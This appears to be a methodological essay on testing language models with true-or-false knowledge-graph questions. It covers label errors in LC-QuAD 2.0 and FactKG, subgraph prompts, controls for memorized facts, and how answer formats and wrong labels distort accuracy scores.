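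### What "false" means

The original LC-QuAD 2.0 files contain queries but no answers. The label of a boolean question is therefore whatever its ASK query returns when someone runs it, even if the graph is missing relevant facts at the time.

Stevie Nicks wrote "Dreams" for Fleetwood Mac, so a person who knows her songs would say that she was a composer. Whether the gold query agrees depends on how Wikidata's editors have recorded her work:

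| What the graph might contain | ASK returns | A well-informed person says |
|---|---|---|
| (Stevie Nicks, field of work, musical composition) | true | yes |
| Nothing about her field of work | false | yes |
| Only (Stevie Nicks, field of work, singing) | false | yes |
| Only (Stevie Nicks, occupation, songwriter) | false | yes |

In the second row, the fact is missing. In the third, the graph contains a different fact, which does not contradict the missing one because a person can have several fields of work. In the last row, the graph has the right information under a relation that the query does not use.

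The closed-world assumption is that anything missing from a database is false. It works well for a complete list, such as an airline's flights for the day, but not for Wikidata, which is incomplete.

Some "false" labels can still be trusted because a recorded fact supports them. If the graph records that *Breaking Bad* had five seasons, "false" is the right answer to whether it had six. The same applies to a question that gives the wrong birthplace when the graph has the right one, since nobody is born in two cities. "False" labels are doubtful for relations that can have many values, such as "field of work", "award received" or "cast member". If a boolean question about one of these is labelled false, the tester needs to check whether the fact is untrue or only unrecorded.

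The wording of the prompt matters because the gold query only checks whether the graph contains a triple, while "Was Stevie Nicks a musical composer?" is a question about the world. If the triple is missing, a model may correctly answer "true" from its training and be marked wrong. Asking "Do these facts state that Stevie Nicks's field of work was musical composition?" removes this conflict, but it also makes the question easier by naming the relation.

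### Questions that do not match their queries

The crowd work is a second source of wrong labels. Ferguson and colleagues searched the benchmark for errors that a program can detect and found them in 13.5% of the items. In 5.8%, the question still contained the template's braces. One such item on Hugging Face reads "What is { shape } of { marble }, the { is not } of which is { ball }?"

Other errors are harder for a program to find. One question asks which "benchmarks organization" manages the improvement of "Organized Inquiry Language". The query shown with it on Hugging Face is about a standards organization and the database language SQL (Structured Query Language). A worker seems to have replaced "Structured Query" with the synonyms "Organized Inquiry". Another question there is about a "financial marker" with "soil" in its title, but its query looks for a beer style with "tripel" in its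 name. These are not boolean questions, but the boolean questions went through the same rounds of rewriting.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, checked samples from 16 KGQA datasets by hand. Two annotators independently reviewed whether each answer was correct, whether the question was clear and, where there was a query, whether it was faithful to the question. They settled disagreements by discussion. They judged 23 of the 60 questions sampled from LC-QuAD 1.0 and 2.0 together to be correct (38.34%), and they report an average of 57% across all 16 datasets.

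The sample is small, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 27% to 51%. Even the upper end is below the average for the 16 datasets, so the two LC-QuAD benchmarks are probably worse than most. The figure does not isolate boolean questions, and the sample is unlikely to have contained many. The sample came from a pool of 7,046 questions, the combined size of the two test sets. A random draw would include about 51 questions from version 2.0, and five or six boolean ones.

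The error rate for boolean questions could be quite different. One common fault in the audit was an incomplete list of answers. For example, the annotation for the supporters on the British coat of arms included the lion but not the unicorn. A true-or-false answer can't be incomplete in this way. A boolean label can also be right by luck, because only two answers are possible and even a query about the wrong fact has a fair chance of returning the right one. On the other hand, a missing fact directly produces a wrong label.

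Zou and colleagues' work suggests that outright mismatches may be less common than the audit implies. To produce a Chinese version of LC-QuAD 2.0, they ran all the gold queries, read them alongside the questions, and corrected mistakes where they could. They ended up with 28,409 questions, 94% of the original number. But they don't report how many they corrected, so the original error rate could be far above 6%.

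Zhang and colleagues also built a replacement benchmark, KGQAGen-10k, with 10,787 questions. Before accepting a question, a program runs its query and compares the result with the proposed answer. The researchers judged 96% of a sample of 300 questions accurate. They were checking their own dataset, but the gap from 38% is large.

### What running the query again can fix

Annotated answers can become outdated as facts change. In the audit, one question from another dataset asked for the current president of Peru, and the annotated answer was Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016. Running a gold query on today's Wikidata replaces an outdated answer if editors have kept the entry current. It does not correct the answer to the question about the financial marker, because that query still returns a beer style.

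For boolean questions, running the query again can also introduce errors. *Modern Baselines for SPARQL Semantic Parsing* reports that only 4,211 of the 6,046 test queries gave a valid response on a copy of Wikidata from October 2021. Most of the other 30% had lost their answers as the graph changed. LC-QuAD 1.0 had the same problem with DBpedia, a knowledge graph drawn from Wikipedia. *Knowledge Graph Question Answering Datasets and Their Generalizability* (Jiang and Usbeck, 2022) reports that 3,253 of its 5,000 questions remained usable when researchers moved from the 2016 version of DBpedia to the 2018 version.

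When a SELECT query no longer matches anything in the knowledge graph, it returns an empty list, and a tester can drop the question. An ASK query that no longer matches returns "false", which looks like a valid answer. Shirai and colleagues kept every question with a valid answer. That rule would remove ASK queries that no longer run, but not those whose triple an editor had deleted or moved to another relation, so a question whose answer was "true" in 2019 could have entered their test as "false".

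It is unclear how often this happens. If true boolean questions had gone out of date at the same rate as the whole test set, three in ten would have become false by 2021. The rate is probably lower, because a simple boolean question depends on one triple, while many of the other questions depend on several, any of which can disappear. A tester can measure the rate by running the ASK queries on an old copy of Wikidata and a current one, then checking by hand every question whose label has changed. Publishing the labels with the date of the copy would let others repeat the test.

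### FactKG and other true-or-false sets

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *FactKG*, took a different route to true-or-false items. They started from WebNLG, a collection in which language experts had written English sentences to express given triples from DBpedia. The sentences served as true claims, and altered versions as false ones. The dataset has 108,674 claims, each labelled "supported" or "refuted". These fall into five types:

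| Type | Claims | Example | How Kim and colleagues made refuted claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hop | 19,530 | AIDAstella was built by Meyer Werft. | Replace an entity or the relation |
| Conjunction | 37,097 | AIDA Cruise line operated the AIDAstella which was built by Meyer Werft. | Replace an entity |
| Existence | 9,172 | Meyer Werft had a parent company. | Use a different relation with the same type of entity |
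| Multi-hop | 27,262 | AIDAstella was built by a company in Papenburg. | Replace an entity |
| Negation | 15,613 | AIDAstella was not built by Meyer Werft in Papenburg. | Add "not", then work out the new label |

A replacement entity had to be of the same type as the original and more than four hops away in DBpedia from every entity in the claim. A language model trained to detect contradictions also had to classify the old and new sentences as contradictory. Kim and colleagues also swapped relations that take the same types of entity, such as "current team" and "former team".

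Two graduate students then reviewed 1,000 of the altered claims and agreed that 99.4% of them were false. If LC-QuAD 2.0's false facts came from similar replacements, few of them are likely to be true by accident, and the greater danger is true facts that have since disappeared from the graph.

The four-hop condition makes the labels more reliable, but it also creates a shortcut. The two entities named in a true one-hop claim are neighbours, while those in a false version that Kim and colleagues made by replacing an entity are more than four hops apart. A program with access to all of DBpedia could tell these claims apart by checking for a short path, without using the relations. The same check would work in principle for the conjunction and multi-hop claims, where replacing an entity was the only method. Scores on one-hop claims with a swapped relation, and on existence claims, which name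 only one entity, are therefore better evidence that a model uses relations than the total score is.

The wording of the claims also reveals some of the answers. Kim and colleagues trained BERT, an older language model, on the claims without any facts from the graph, and it scored 65.20%, compared with 51.35% for always choosing the more common label. Part of that gain may come from knowledge of Wikipedia, which was in BERT's original training data. But BlueBERT, a version trained on biomedical text instead, still reached 59.93%, so the claims themselves must contain clues.

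Recent systems do much better with the graph. *DARE* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 88.12% accuracy with a small language model that retrieves facts and argues both for and against each claim. Accuracy was 95.23% on existence claims and 77.28% on multi-hop claims. Without the two-sided argument, overall accuracy fell by almost 25 percentage points, because the model became strongly inclined to answer "supported". Results from different papers are not always directly comparable, because some don't use the full test set of 9,041 claims. *ClaimPKG* (Pham, Nguyen and Bui, 2025), for instance, used a random sample of 2,000.

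FactKG's facts date from October 2015, so a model's answers may conflict with some labels if they rely on newer information. Missing facts are also a problem, mainly for existence claims. A firm may have a parent company even if DBpedia lists none.

Other sets of boolean questions are small. *SAGA* counts 61 in the test set of QALD-10, a benchmark over Wikidata, and only three in the QALD-9-plus test set. With three questions, one answer changes the score by 33 percentage points.

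In *CR-LT-KGQA*, Guo, Toroghi and Sanner (2024) present 200 questions and 150 claims that require common sense as well as facts. They adapted these from existing sets of true-or-false items, replacing famous people and places with obscure ones so that a model could not easily answer from memory. One question is whether someone in Victor Povzner's hometown could take a taxi to the Jamjuree Art Gallery. Wikidata places the hometown in Canada and the gallery in Thailand, so the answer is no.

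That answer follows from facts in the graph, and a second annotator confirmed for every item that Wikidata contained the facts needed. This is a sounder basis for "false" than an ASK query without a match, but it does not remove the problem entirely. Another of their examples is the question of whether any of Ibrahim Moustafa's children followed in his footsteps. A "no" is only safe if Wikidata lists all of his children and their careers.

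## Putting the graph in the prompt and checking that the model uses it

A benchmark such as LC-QuAD 2.0 supplies questions and gold queries, but the tester must decide how the model accesses the facts. The four common methods measure different things.

### Four ways to set the task

| Task | What the model receives | What the score mainly measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from memory | The question alone | Facts learned in training | Any use of a graph |
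| Write a query | The question, sometimes with identifiers | Translation into SPARQL | Reading the facts, which the query engine does |
| Explore with tools | The question and functions that fetch nearby facts | Deciding where to look, and then reading | A way to tell bad searching from bad reading |
| Read a subgraph | The question and a selection of triples | Picking out facts and combining them | Finding those facts in the full graph |

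Language models can answer a substantial share of KGQA questions from memory alone. *GraphWalk* (2026) cites earlier work in which they scored more than 30% on KGQA benchmarks without any access to the graph.

Writing a Wikidata query requires remembering arbitrary identifiers, such as Q7186 for Marie Curie, which has little to do with reasoning. Sharma, Pal and Zouaq (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Language Model-based SPARQL Query Generation Using Post-Generation Memory Retrieval*, gave GPT-4o 25 worked examples and had it write queries for LC-QuAD 2.0. They report an 81% rate of hallucinated identifiers and an F1 of 17 out of 100. F1 gives partial credit by combining precision, the share of the model's answer that is right, with recall, the share of the right answer that the model gave.

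Sharma and colleagues then had the model write names and short descriptions instead of identifiers, and used a separate program to look up the identifiers. F1 rose to 62, and hallucinated identifiers almost disappeared. The identifiers had therefore caused most of the low score. The lookup was easier than it would be in practice, because the program searched only identifiers that occur in the dataset. But making the list nine times as long by adding irrelevant entries lowered query accuracy by only about 4%.

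*SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat et al., 2025) tested exploration on linked pages generated from Wikidata facts. A model saw one page at a time, could click a link or go back, and had 30 steps to reach a target page that was typically five links away. When only the links were visible, 48% of GPT-5-mini's steps mentioned an entity that it had not yet seen on any page. For example, one model placed Ghent in Belgium and predicted that its page would link to Brussels, although Belgium had not yet appeared. A model can therefore succeed at exploring by using memory as well as by searching and reading.

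With a subgraph in the prompt, the tester knows which facts the model was given and can change any of them. The drawback is that the model does not have to find the facts itself.

### Cutting a subgraph out of Wikidata

Shirai and colleagues made a subgraph for each of their boolean questions as follows:

1. Parse the gold query to find the entities and relations it needs.
2. Fetch the part of Wikidata within three hops of each of those entities.
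3. Sample 5 neighbours at a distance of one hop, 4 at two hops and 3 at three hops.
4. Fetch the names of everything in the sample, and remove entities that have no name.
5. Make sure that the sample still contains what the gold query needs.

The third step has two possible readings. If the numbers are totals, each entity brings in at most 5 + 4 + 3 = 12 others. If they apply at every node, it can bring in up to 5 + 5 × 4 + 5 × 4 × 3 = 85. The largest graph in the test had 188 nodes, so the second reading is more likely.

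One of their examples concerns the LuAZ-967, a Soviet amphibious vehicle. The subgraph has 12 triples, including these:

```
(LuAZ-967, wheelbase, 1800)
(LuAZ-967, width, 1712)
(LuAZ-967, length, 3682)
(LuAZ-967, subclass of, amphibious vehicle)
(amphibious vehicle, subclass of, watercraft)
```

The question is whether the wheelbase equals 1800. One triple contains the answer, and the facts two hops away aren't needed. The number 1800 occurs nowhere else in the subgraph, so a model could find it and answer "true" without reading the word "wheelbase". "Is the wheelbase equal to 1712?" would be a better test, because 1712 appears in the subgraph as the width.

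The recipe removes several difficulties of real question answering. It uses the gold query to identify the right entity when two share a name, and it guarantees that the relevant fact is among at most a few hundred triples, rather than anywhere in Wikidata.

The fifth step guarantees very little for false questions, because an ASK query for a wheelbase of 1900 also returns "false" on a subgraph with no wheelbase in it. A tester can avoid this by making sure the subgraph always includes the recorded fact that conflicts with the false statement.

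As in FactKG, a model may also be able to spot many false questions by checking whether two entities are connected, the skill that reachability practice trains. Some false questions therefore need to use entities that are connected, but by a different relation from the one in the question.

### What happens when the answer's triples are missing

*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) measures how far answers depend on the triples in the prompt. It uses 125 questions over Wikidata, 82 from LC-QuAD 2.0 and 43 from QALD-10, and tests six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in 16 experiments with 30,841 trials. Each question normally came with 50 triples. Some made up the answer path, the triples that the gold query passes through, and the rest were real facts about nearby entities.

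The answers to these questions are mostly entities, so guessing scores close to zero. On boolean questions, guessing would score about 50%, so the same dependence on the graph would produce a much smaller drop.

Canedo used two main prompts. The strict one told the model to answer using only the provided facts and to cite the triples it used. The permissive one let it combine the facts with its own knowledge.

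In one experiment, Canedo replaced each question's entire subgraph with another question's. F1 fell from 0.627 to 0.231 under the permissive prompt and from 0.579 to 0.005 under the strict prompt. Almost all of the remaining score under the permissive prompt came from memory. With the wrong subgraph, F1 under this prompt was 0.551 on questions that the models could answer without a graph and 0.006 on the others.

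Another experiment kept the answer path and replaced only the triples around it. Replacing all of them changed F1 by 0.003 (95% interval −0.019 to +0.031). This experiment covered four of the six models, all under the strict prompt. Memory does not explain the result, because the change was also small (0.015) on the 48 questions the models could not answer unaided.

The models needed the answer path and handled the irrelevant facts around it well. But the path made up 23 of the 50 triples on average, so nearly half of the triples were relevant. The replacements were also easy to dismiss because they concerned another question's entities. The original padding did no more harm than the replacements, but Canedo did not choose it to mislead either. If the question is where Ada was born, a triple such as (Ada, works in, Berlin) is harder to dismiss. Canedo also did not test prompts with only part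 of the answer path missing.

### A finding that came from the instruction

The instruction to use only the provided facts has a large effect of its own. With no facts in the prompt, the models scored 0.299 when they were free to use what they knew and 0.035 under the strict instruction. A reworded strict instruction gave 0.019. (Canedo describes the looser prompt inconsistently, first as the permissive prompt and later as a plain request to answer to the best of the model's knowledge.)

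This effect led Canedo to a false conclusion. The first version of the analysis compared models that had the graph and the strict instruction with models that had neither, so only the models without a graph were free to use their memory. The graph appeared to lower F1 by 0.082 on three-hop questions and by 0.338 on four-hop questions, which Canedo took as evidence that graphs written out as text interfere with longer reasoning.

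When the prompts with and without the graph both had the strict instruction, the graph raised the score at one, two and three hops. At four hops the gain was 0.147, but with only 12 questions, this could be chance. Canedo retracted the original finding. The mistake is easy to make because an instruction to use the provided facts looks pointless when there are none.

Despite the retraction, a graph may sometimes lower scores. When models given a graph could also use their own knowledge, they scored 0.425 on the four-hop questions, compared with 0.545 without a graph. However, the two prompts still differed in wording, and only 4 of the 12 subgraphs contained the answer.

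Canedo also tried to measure how much the strict instruction lowers performance when the right facts are present, but could not, because the strict prompt required a fixed answer format and the permissive one did not. The strict prompt appeared either to lower F1 by 0.045 or to raise it by 0.039, depending on how the scoring program read the free-form answers.

If a Boolean question comes with no facts and allows only "true" or "false", a model that follows the strict instruction to rely on the facts alone has good reason to answer "false" every time, since no fact supports the statement. Its score then equals the share of questions whose correct answer is "false". A safer design tests the model with and without facts under each of the two instructions, using the same answer format in all four runs. The example prompt that Shirai and colleagues print for triples has no instruction to rely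 on the facts alone, so their models may have used both the supplied facts and knowledge from training.

### Hops, benchmarks and missing answers

Canedo's scores fall steeply as the number of hops rises, but the cause is unclear:

| Hops | Source | Questions | F1, no facts | F1, with facts | Subgraphs with every answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LC-QuAD 2.0 | 46 | 0.014 | 0.823 | 46 of 46 |
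| 2 | LC-QuAD 2.0 | 36 | 0.046 | 0.567 | 30 of 36 |
| 3 | QALD-10 | 29 | 0.044 | 0.311 | 11 of 23 |
| 4 | QALD-10 | 12 | 0.061 | 0.208 | 4 of 11 |

Both F1 columns are for the strict prompt. The last column leaves out questions whose answer is a count, because the subgraph does not contain the count itself. The table omits two questions with five or six hops.

Every question with one or two hops comes from LC-QuAD 2.0, and every question with more hops comes from QALD-10. Canedo points out that the fall could reflect either the number of hops or some other difference between the benchmarks. QALD-10's questions have 7.7 correct answers on average, compared with 3.1 for LC-QuAD 2.0, and a model has to list them all for full marks.

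The missing answers are a more basic problem. Of the 82 LC-QuAD subgraphs, 76 contained all the correct answers, but only 16 of the 43 QALD-10 subgraphs did. For "Where is the poet Alexander Pope buried?", the subgraph had triples about Alexander von Humboldt, Jenson Button and Alex Salmond, because the program that matched names to entities had picked the wrong person. A model that read those triples correctly and declined to answer would have scored zero on this question.

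Canedo also reports that the models scored 0.270 on QALD-10 with a graph and 0.427 without one. This comparison seems to mix the prompts again, because the no-graph scores for the two benchmarks average about 0.30 over all 125 questions, which matches the looser prompt and not the strict one.

The number of hops here is the number of relations in the gold query. Of the 43 longer questions, only 11 were simple chains. Another 17 had a relation that could repeat any number of times, and 10 put at least three conditions on one entity.

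If the subgraph in a boolean test omits the triple that makes a question true, "false" becomes the natural reading of the prompt, and the test penalizes the model for reading carefully. Running each gold query on the subgraph and comparing the result with the label catches these cases with little effort.

### Format, order and size

In Canedo's study, the order of the triples made no measurable difference, and enlarging the subgraph from 50 triples to 200 changed F1 by only 0.007.

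Padding the answer path with other triples made no reliable difference on the 77 questions common to all conditions. F1 was 0.752 for the path alone, 0.737 for 25 triples and 0.730 for 50. An early result had suggested that padding helps, with F1 rising from 0.591 for the path alone to 0.737 for 25 triples, but the program had skipped some questions in some conditions, and the questions left in the 25-triple condition were easier.

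Guiding the models did not help either. Giving them one hop's triples at a time produced an F1 of 0.520, compared with 0.578 when they received the whole subgraph at once. Telling them to think step by step lowered F1 by 0.020 to 0.043 on questions with two to four hops.

Readable relation names seem to matter. Canedo wrote the same triples in seven formats. On one-hop questions, the five formats that included relation names scored within 0.021 of each other. Including the other two, which gave only codes such as P166 for "award received", widened the spread to 0.234.

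The KG-LLM-Bench results suggest the same thing. Markowitz and colleagues built the benchmark from a part of Wikidata about present and historical countries, and wrote each subgraph in five formats. Across all tasks, models averaged 41% to 42% with plain lists of triples and two simple nested formats, and 34% to 35% with two standard web formats, Turtle and JSON-LD. The web formats used codes in the triples and defined them elsewhere in the prompt. They were also far longer. A plain list took about 2,600 tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, while JSON-LD took 13,500. Neither study varied the names and the syntax separately, so the names are only the most likely explanation for the difference.

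Order may still matter for counting. KG-LLM-Bench's prompts grouped triples by subject, so an entity's outgoing arrows were listed together while its incoming arrows were scattered. The models, which were from 2024, were better at finding the entity with the most outgoing arrows than the one with the most incoming arrows. When they had to count, accuracy was above 80% if the right answer was 1 and stayed above 50% up to 4, but it dropped towards 10% for larger counts.

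### Questions the model could answer anyway

The simplest check for memory is the no-graph baseline, which shows how many questions the model can answer without the graph. Guessing inflates this score on boolean questions, so it needs to be corrected. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest at random, it scores *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, so a no-graph score of 70% means that it knows about 40% of the answers. When the model has the graph and also remembers the answer, the baseline does not show which one it used.

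Some testers use the baseline as a filter. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (2025) describes discarding every question that an agent answered correctly at least once in three attempts without searching. This works when a lucky guess is unlikely. With true-or-false questions, random guessing succeeds at least once in three attempts with probability 1 − (1/2)³ = 87.5%, so the filter would discard about seven out of eight questions that the model knew nothing about. It is better to keep all the questions and report separate scores for those the model answers correctly every time over many attempts.

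Filters also go out of date. Gu and colleagues give the example of MuSiQue, a 2021 benchmark whose questions were meant to be unanswerable without the accompanying documents. Llama 3.3 70B, released in 2024, gets an F1 of over 26 out of 100 without the documents.

A model can learn a benchmark's answers in several ways. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes training on a benchmark's practice examples, which makes its style of question familiar, from training on the test questions. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) adds that broad training can cover the facts behind the questions even if the model never saw the benchmark. Searching the training data for the benchmark's text does not detect this last kind of exposure. LC-QuAD 2.0 is vulnerable to all three, since it has been public for years and its entities come from a list of important Wikipedia topics.

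Gashkov, Perevalov and colleagues (2025), in *SPARQL Query Generation with LLMs*, tested whether models use memorized data when they write queries. They ran 11 openly available models on QALD-9-plus, a benchmark over Wikidata, under three conditions. Given only the question, the best model, Mistral-Large, wrote a correct query for 6% of the questions. When the prompt also included the names and Wikidata identifiers of everything the query needed, it reached 61%. In the third condition, the researchers replaced the identifiers with random numbers and removed the word "Wikidata". The prompt still contained everything necessary, but Mistral-Large fell to 46%, and Qwen 2.5 72B fell from 56% to 50%.

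The models also used Wikidata's real identifiers in queries for the disguised graph, at a rate of 32% for Mistral-Large. They can only have learned these identifiers in training.

On MCWQ, a rarely used benchmark over the same graph, the best score was 15% with real identifiers and 1% with disguised ones. Gashkov and colleagues attribute the gap between MCWQ and QALD-9-plus to memorization. They reworded MCWQ's clumsier questions and saw no noticeable improvement, which rules out clumsy wording as the explanation. However, MCWQ's questions often contain more conditions than those in QALD-9-plus, so difficulty may explain part of the gap.

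The fall from 61% to 46% is cleaner evidence because the questions were the same. But it does not prove that Mistral-Large had memorized the benchmark, because familiarity with Wikidata's identifiers and the way people usually query it would produce a similar fall.

### Invented names

Replacing every name in the question and the graph with an invented one leaves the arrows, relations and correct answer intact, but makes memories of the entities useless. Markowitz and colleagues did this for all five tasks in KG-LLM-Bench, with about 700 made-up country names. The average score barely moved:

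| Task | Real names | Invented names |
|---|---|---|
| Is this triple in the graph? | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| Count a relation | 42.3% | 42.0% |
| Count neighbours that have a relation | 44.3% | 43.2% |
| Find the entity with the most links | 12.4% | 15.5% |
| Find a shortest path | 7.5% | 5.5% |
| All tasks | 38.5% | 38.3% |

The overall figure hides some variation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained three percentage points with invented names, and Gemini 1.5 Flash lost almost three.

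Markowitz and colleagues attribute the small difference to how they made the questions. Each subgraph contained only some of the facts about a country, and the correct answer depended on that selection. Knowing how many neighbours France really has does not help if the subgraph lists only three. Such knowledge does help with LC-QuAD 2.0, whose questions are about the world, so the small difference does not show that memory is unimportant in KGQA generally.

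To examine the effect of world knowledge more closely, Gu and colleagues turned 161,000 Wikidata facts into two matching sets of documents, one with real names and one with invented names. When the models answered 1,200 multi-hop questions without any documents, F1 was about 20 out of 100 for real names and almost zero for invented ones. With the right documents in the prompt, the models did as well or better with the invented names.

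When the models had to retrieve the documents first, they still did better with real names than with invented ones. With a single search, GPT-5-mini's advantage from real names was 4 points larger than it had been without documents. Retrieval itself worked worse for invented names, which is a reason to test how well models read documents separately from how well they find them.

*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) found that models did worse on fictitious texts than on real ones, even with the text in the prompt. The study used the opening sections of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, with 12 questions about each, and ten fictitious versions of every text with new names, numbers and dates. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the text, all nine models scored 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points lower on the fictitious versions. The losses were generally largest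 on questions that involved neither calculation nor dates. Over all the questions, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%.

The two results may differ because the studies used different kinds of text. Tighidet and colleagues used passages that the models had probably read in training, so the wording was familiar too, while Gu and colleagues generated theirs. Neither study put triples in the prompt. A list of triples is probably closer to the generated documents, but a tester should measure the difference for each model rather than assume it is zero.

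Checking whether wrong answers match the real-world answer is not enough. In *MemoReason*, only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers to reasoning questions matched it. Familiar names helped the model in some way other than letting it recite an answer.

Invented names are especially useful for boolean questions over Wikidata. A model may have learned in training that Stevie Nicks is a composer, even if the graph omits it, but it can't have learned anything about a made-up singer, so its only evidence is in the prompt. If the graph is removed, the model's score should fall to chance. If it stays higher, some answers can be guessed from the wording of the questions.

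The replacement has to be thorough. If Toronto becomes Metrovale, the University of Toronto has to become the University of Metrovale, as it does in Gu and colleagues' work. Even after a famous person's name is replaced, a birth date can identify them. A new name should also suggest the same kind of thing as the old one, or the model loses information it would normally have. In *MemoReason*, accuracy was lowest when around half of the names and numbers were replaced, and it partly recovered when all of them were.

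### Altered facts

A tester can also keep the real names and change a fact. Suppose the prompt contains (Marie Curie, place of birth, Paris), and the question is "According to these facts, was Marie Curie born in Warsaw?" The right answer is now "false", but the answer from memory is "true". If the tester asks the question once with the original triple and once with the altered one, a model that answers from memory gets exactly one right, as with the label-swapped pairs. Memory therefore cannot explain a high score on such pairs.

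An altered triple creates a new problem because it can conflict with what the model learned in training. The model may read the triple correctly but treat it as a mistake and answer "true". That would be reasonable if the prompt didn't include the words "according to these facts". Canedo cites an earlier study in which models set aside their own knowledge in favour of retrieved text about 60% of the time. A low score on altered facts can therefore result from rejecting the triples as well as from misreading them. Canedo's own swap of whole subgraphs doesn't test this, because triples about another question's entities don't contradict anything.

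Altering facts can also introduce contradictions. If Marie Curie's birthplace changes to Paris but another triple still gives her country of birth as Poland, the question may no longer have one right answer. Tighidet and colleagues dealt with this by writing rules for each text, for example that the dead and injured must still add up to total casualties. The annotation took about two hours per document, even with a language model writing the first drafts.

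### Fictional graphs

The most thorough control is to generate a graph that never described anything real, so that models can't recall its facts from memory. *GraphWalk* uses random graphs whose entities, relations and properties all have meaningless labels, and lets models explore them with tools.

But meaningless relation names also remove a large part of KGQA. If a relation is called "R4", the question has to refer to R4, and the model no longer needs to work out that "Where does Ada come from?" means "born in". The remaining task is a search over labeled relations, which is closer to a synthetic graph task than to a question about Marie Curie. A high score on it is weak evidence that the model can read relations in ordinary language.

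Keeping ordinary relation names and inventing only the entities and facts, as in the examples about Ada and Lyon's other residents, restores that step. The generated facts must then fit what the relations mean. If the generator assigns facts at random, people may be born after they die or have a city as a parent, which can create the same conflict for the model as altered facts do. Random graphs also lack Wikidata's uneven structure, in which a few entities have thousands of links and most have only a few. Taking the structure from Wikidata and changing the names, as Gu and colleagues did, avoids both problems, though it carries over any errors in the original facts. Researchers also train models on fictional worlds, and those models must then be tested on different ones.

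## Scoring true-or-false answers and the reasoning behind them

Even with well-controlled prompts, a boolean test produces only "true" and "false" answers, and a single accuracy percentage can leave out a lot about them. In a hypothetical test of 500 questions, the correct answer is "true" for 260 (52%) and "false" for 240. Model A answers 350 correctly, so it scores 70%.

### The baseline and the two kinds of question

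A program that always answers "true" would score 52% on this test. Model A scores 18 points above this majority baseline. The baseline in Shirai and colleagues' test was almost the same, at 52.2%. They label it "Random" in their results table, although random guessing would average 50%.

Splitting the questions by their correct answer shows where Model A's points come from:

| Correct answer | Questions | Model A answers "true" | Model A answers "false" | Accuracy |
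|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 260 | 234 | 26 | 90.0% |
| False | 240 | 124 | 116 | 48.3% |

Model A gets almost all the true questions right but fewer than half of the false ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of those two rates, is 69.2%. A model can't raise this score just by favouring one answer because, as with the label-swapped pairs, a model that ignores the question averages 50% however often it answers "true". Model A can therefore tell true from false to some extent, but it leans heavily towards "true". Other models default to "no".

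Balanced accuracy is close to plain accuracy here because the test is split almost evenly between true and false answers. The difference matters more for uneven groups of questions. Among the 156 questions in Shirai and colleagues' test that didn't involve numbers, always giving the most common answer would score 61.6% on plain accuracy but 50% on balanced accuracy.

### Answers that the marking program cannot read

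A marking program looks for the answer in a fixed place, such as between two tags, and usually counts a response as wrong if it finds nothing there, so scores can fall far below 50%.

Suppose another model gives no readable answer to 150 of the 500 questions and gets 60% of the other 350 right. It scores 210 out of 500, or 42%. Now suppose training teaches it to end every response with "true" or "false", and 60% of its answers are still right. Its score rises to 60%. The 18-point gain comes only from learning the format, though it could be mistaken for better reasoning.

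Something like this probably happened in Shirai and colleagues' experiments. One of their methods, P-Tuning, leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains extra input that goes in with every prompt. The resulting model scored 29.1% on the LC-QuAD 2.0 questions. Missing answers are a likelier explanation than very consistent errors, because if the model had given a readable answer every time, reversing its answers would have scored 70.9%.

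On another task, which asked whether a graph had a cycle through a given node, the researchers' LoRA-trained model scored 34.8%. They found that the models tended to follow the search steps correctly but didn't stop when they got back to the starting node, so they often never reached an answer. After 30 more training examples for each of four new tasks, the LoRA model scored 99.4% on this one. Much of that gain probably came from learning when to stop.

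A results table should therefore give separate counts of right, wrong and unreadable answers. Accuracy among only the readable answers is also useful, but it overstates the performance of a model that fails to finish the hard questions.

The rules for reading answers can determine which condition scores higher, as they did between Canedo's strict and permissive prompts. A backup rule for free-form text recovered 76 answers, all from the permissive prompt. Adding this rule reversed which prompt scored higher, and the difference was statistically significant both with and without it, so testing more questions would not have resolved the conflict. Testers can avoid this problem by requiring the same answer format in every condition and checking a sample of unreadable responses by hand.

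### Easy questions that hide hard ones

Suppose 300 of the 500 questions ask about a number, such as the length of a vehicle, and Model A answers 255 of them correctly (85%). It then answers only 95 of the other 200 correctly (47.5%), so its overall score of 70% is a poor estimate of its accuracy on either group.

Shirai and colleagues' untrained model shows the same pattern. It scored 70.7% overall but 51.9% on the 156 questions without numbers, almost ten points below the majority baseline for that group. This implies a score of about 80% on the 319 questions with numbers. Many of those may need only a lookup and a comparison, whereas a question without numbers, such as "Did Pope Paul VI work in both Rome and Munich?", requires two separate facts.

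Every question type needs its own score and baseline. It is best to choose the types before seeing the results, because if a tester checks enough small groups, one will look unusual by chance.

### What wrong labels do to a score

Let *a* be a model's true accuracy, and suppose that a share *e* of the labels has been flipped at random. The model gets credit in two cases. It can be right on a question with a correct label, which happens with probability *a*(1 − *e*), or wrong on a question with a flipped label, which happens with probability (1 − *a*)*e*. Its expected score is the sum:

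*s* = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

For a model that is right 90% of the time, *e* = 0.1 gives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and *e* = 0.3 gives 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66.

| True accuracy | Score if 10% of labels are wrong | Score if 30% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 66% | 58% |
| 90% | 82% | 66% |
| 100% | 90% | 70% |

Random errors at rate *e* pull every score towards 50% and multiply the gap between two models by 1 − 2*e*. A true gap of 20 points becomes 16 points at *e* = 0.1 and 8 points at *e* = 0.3.

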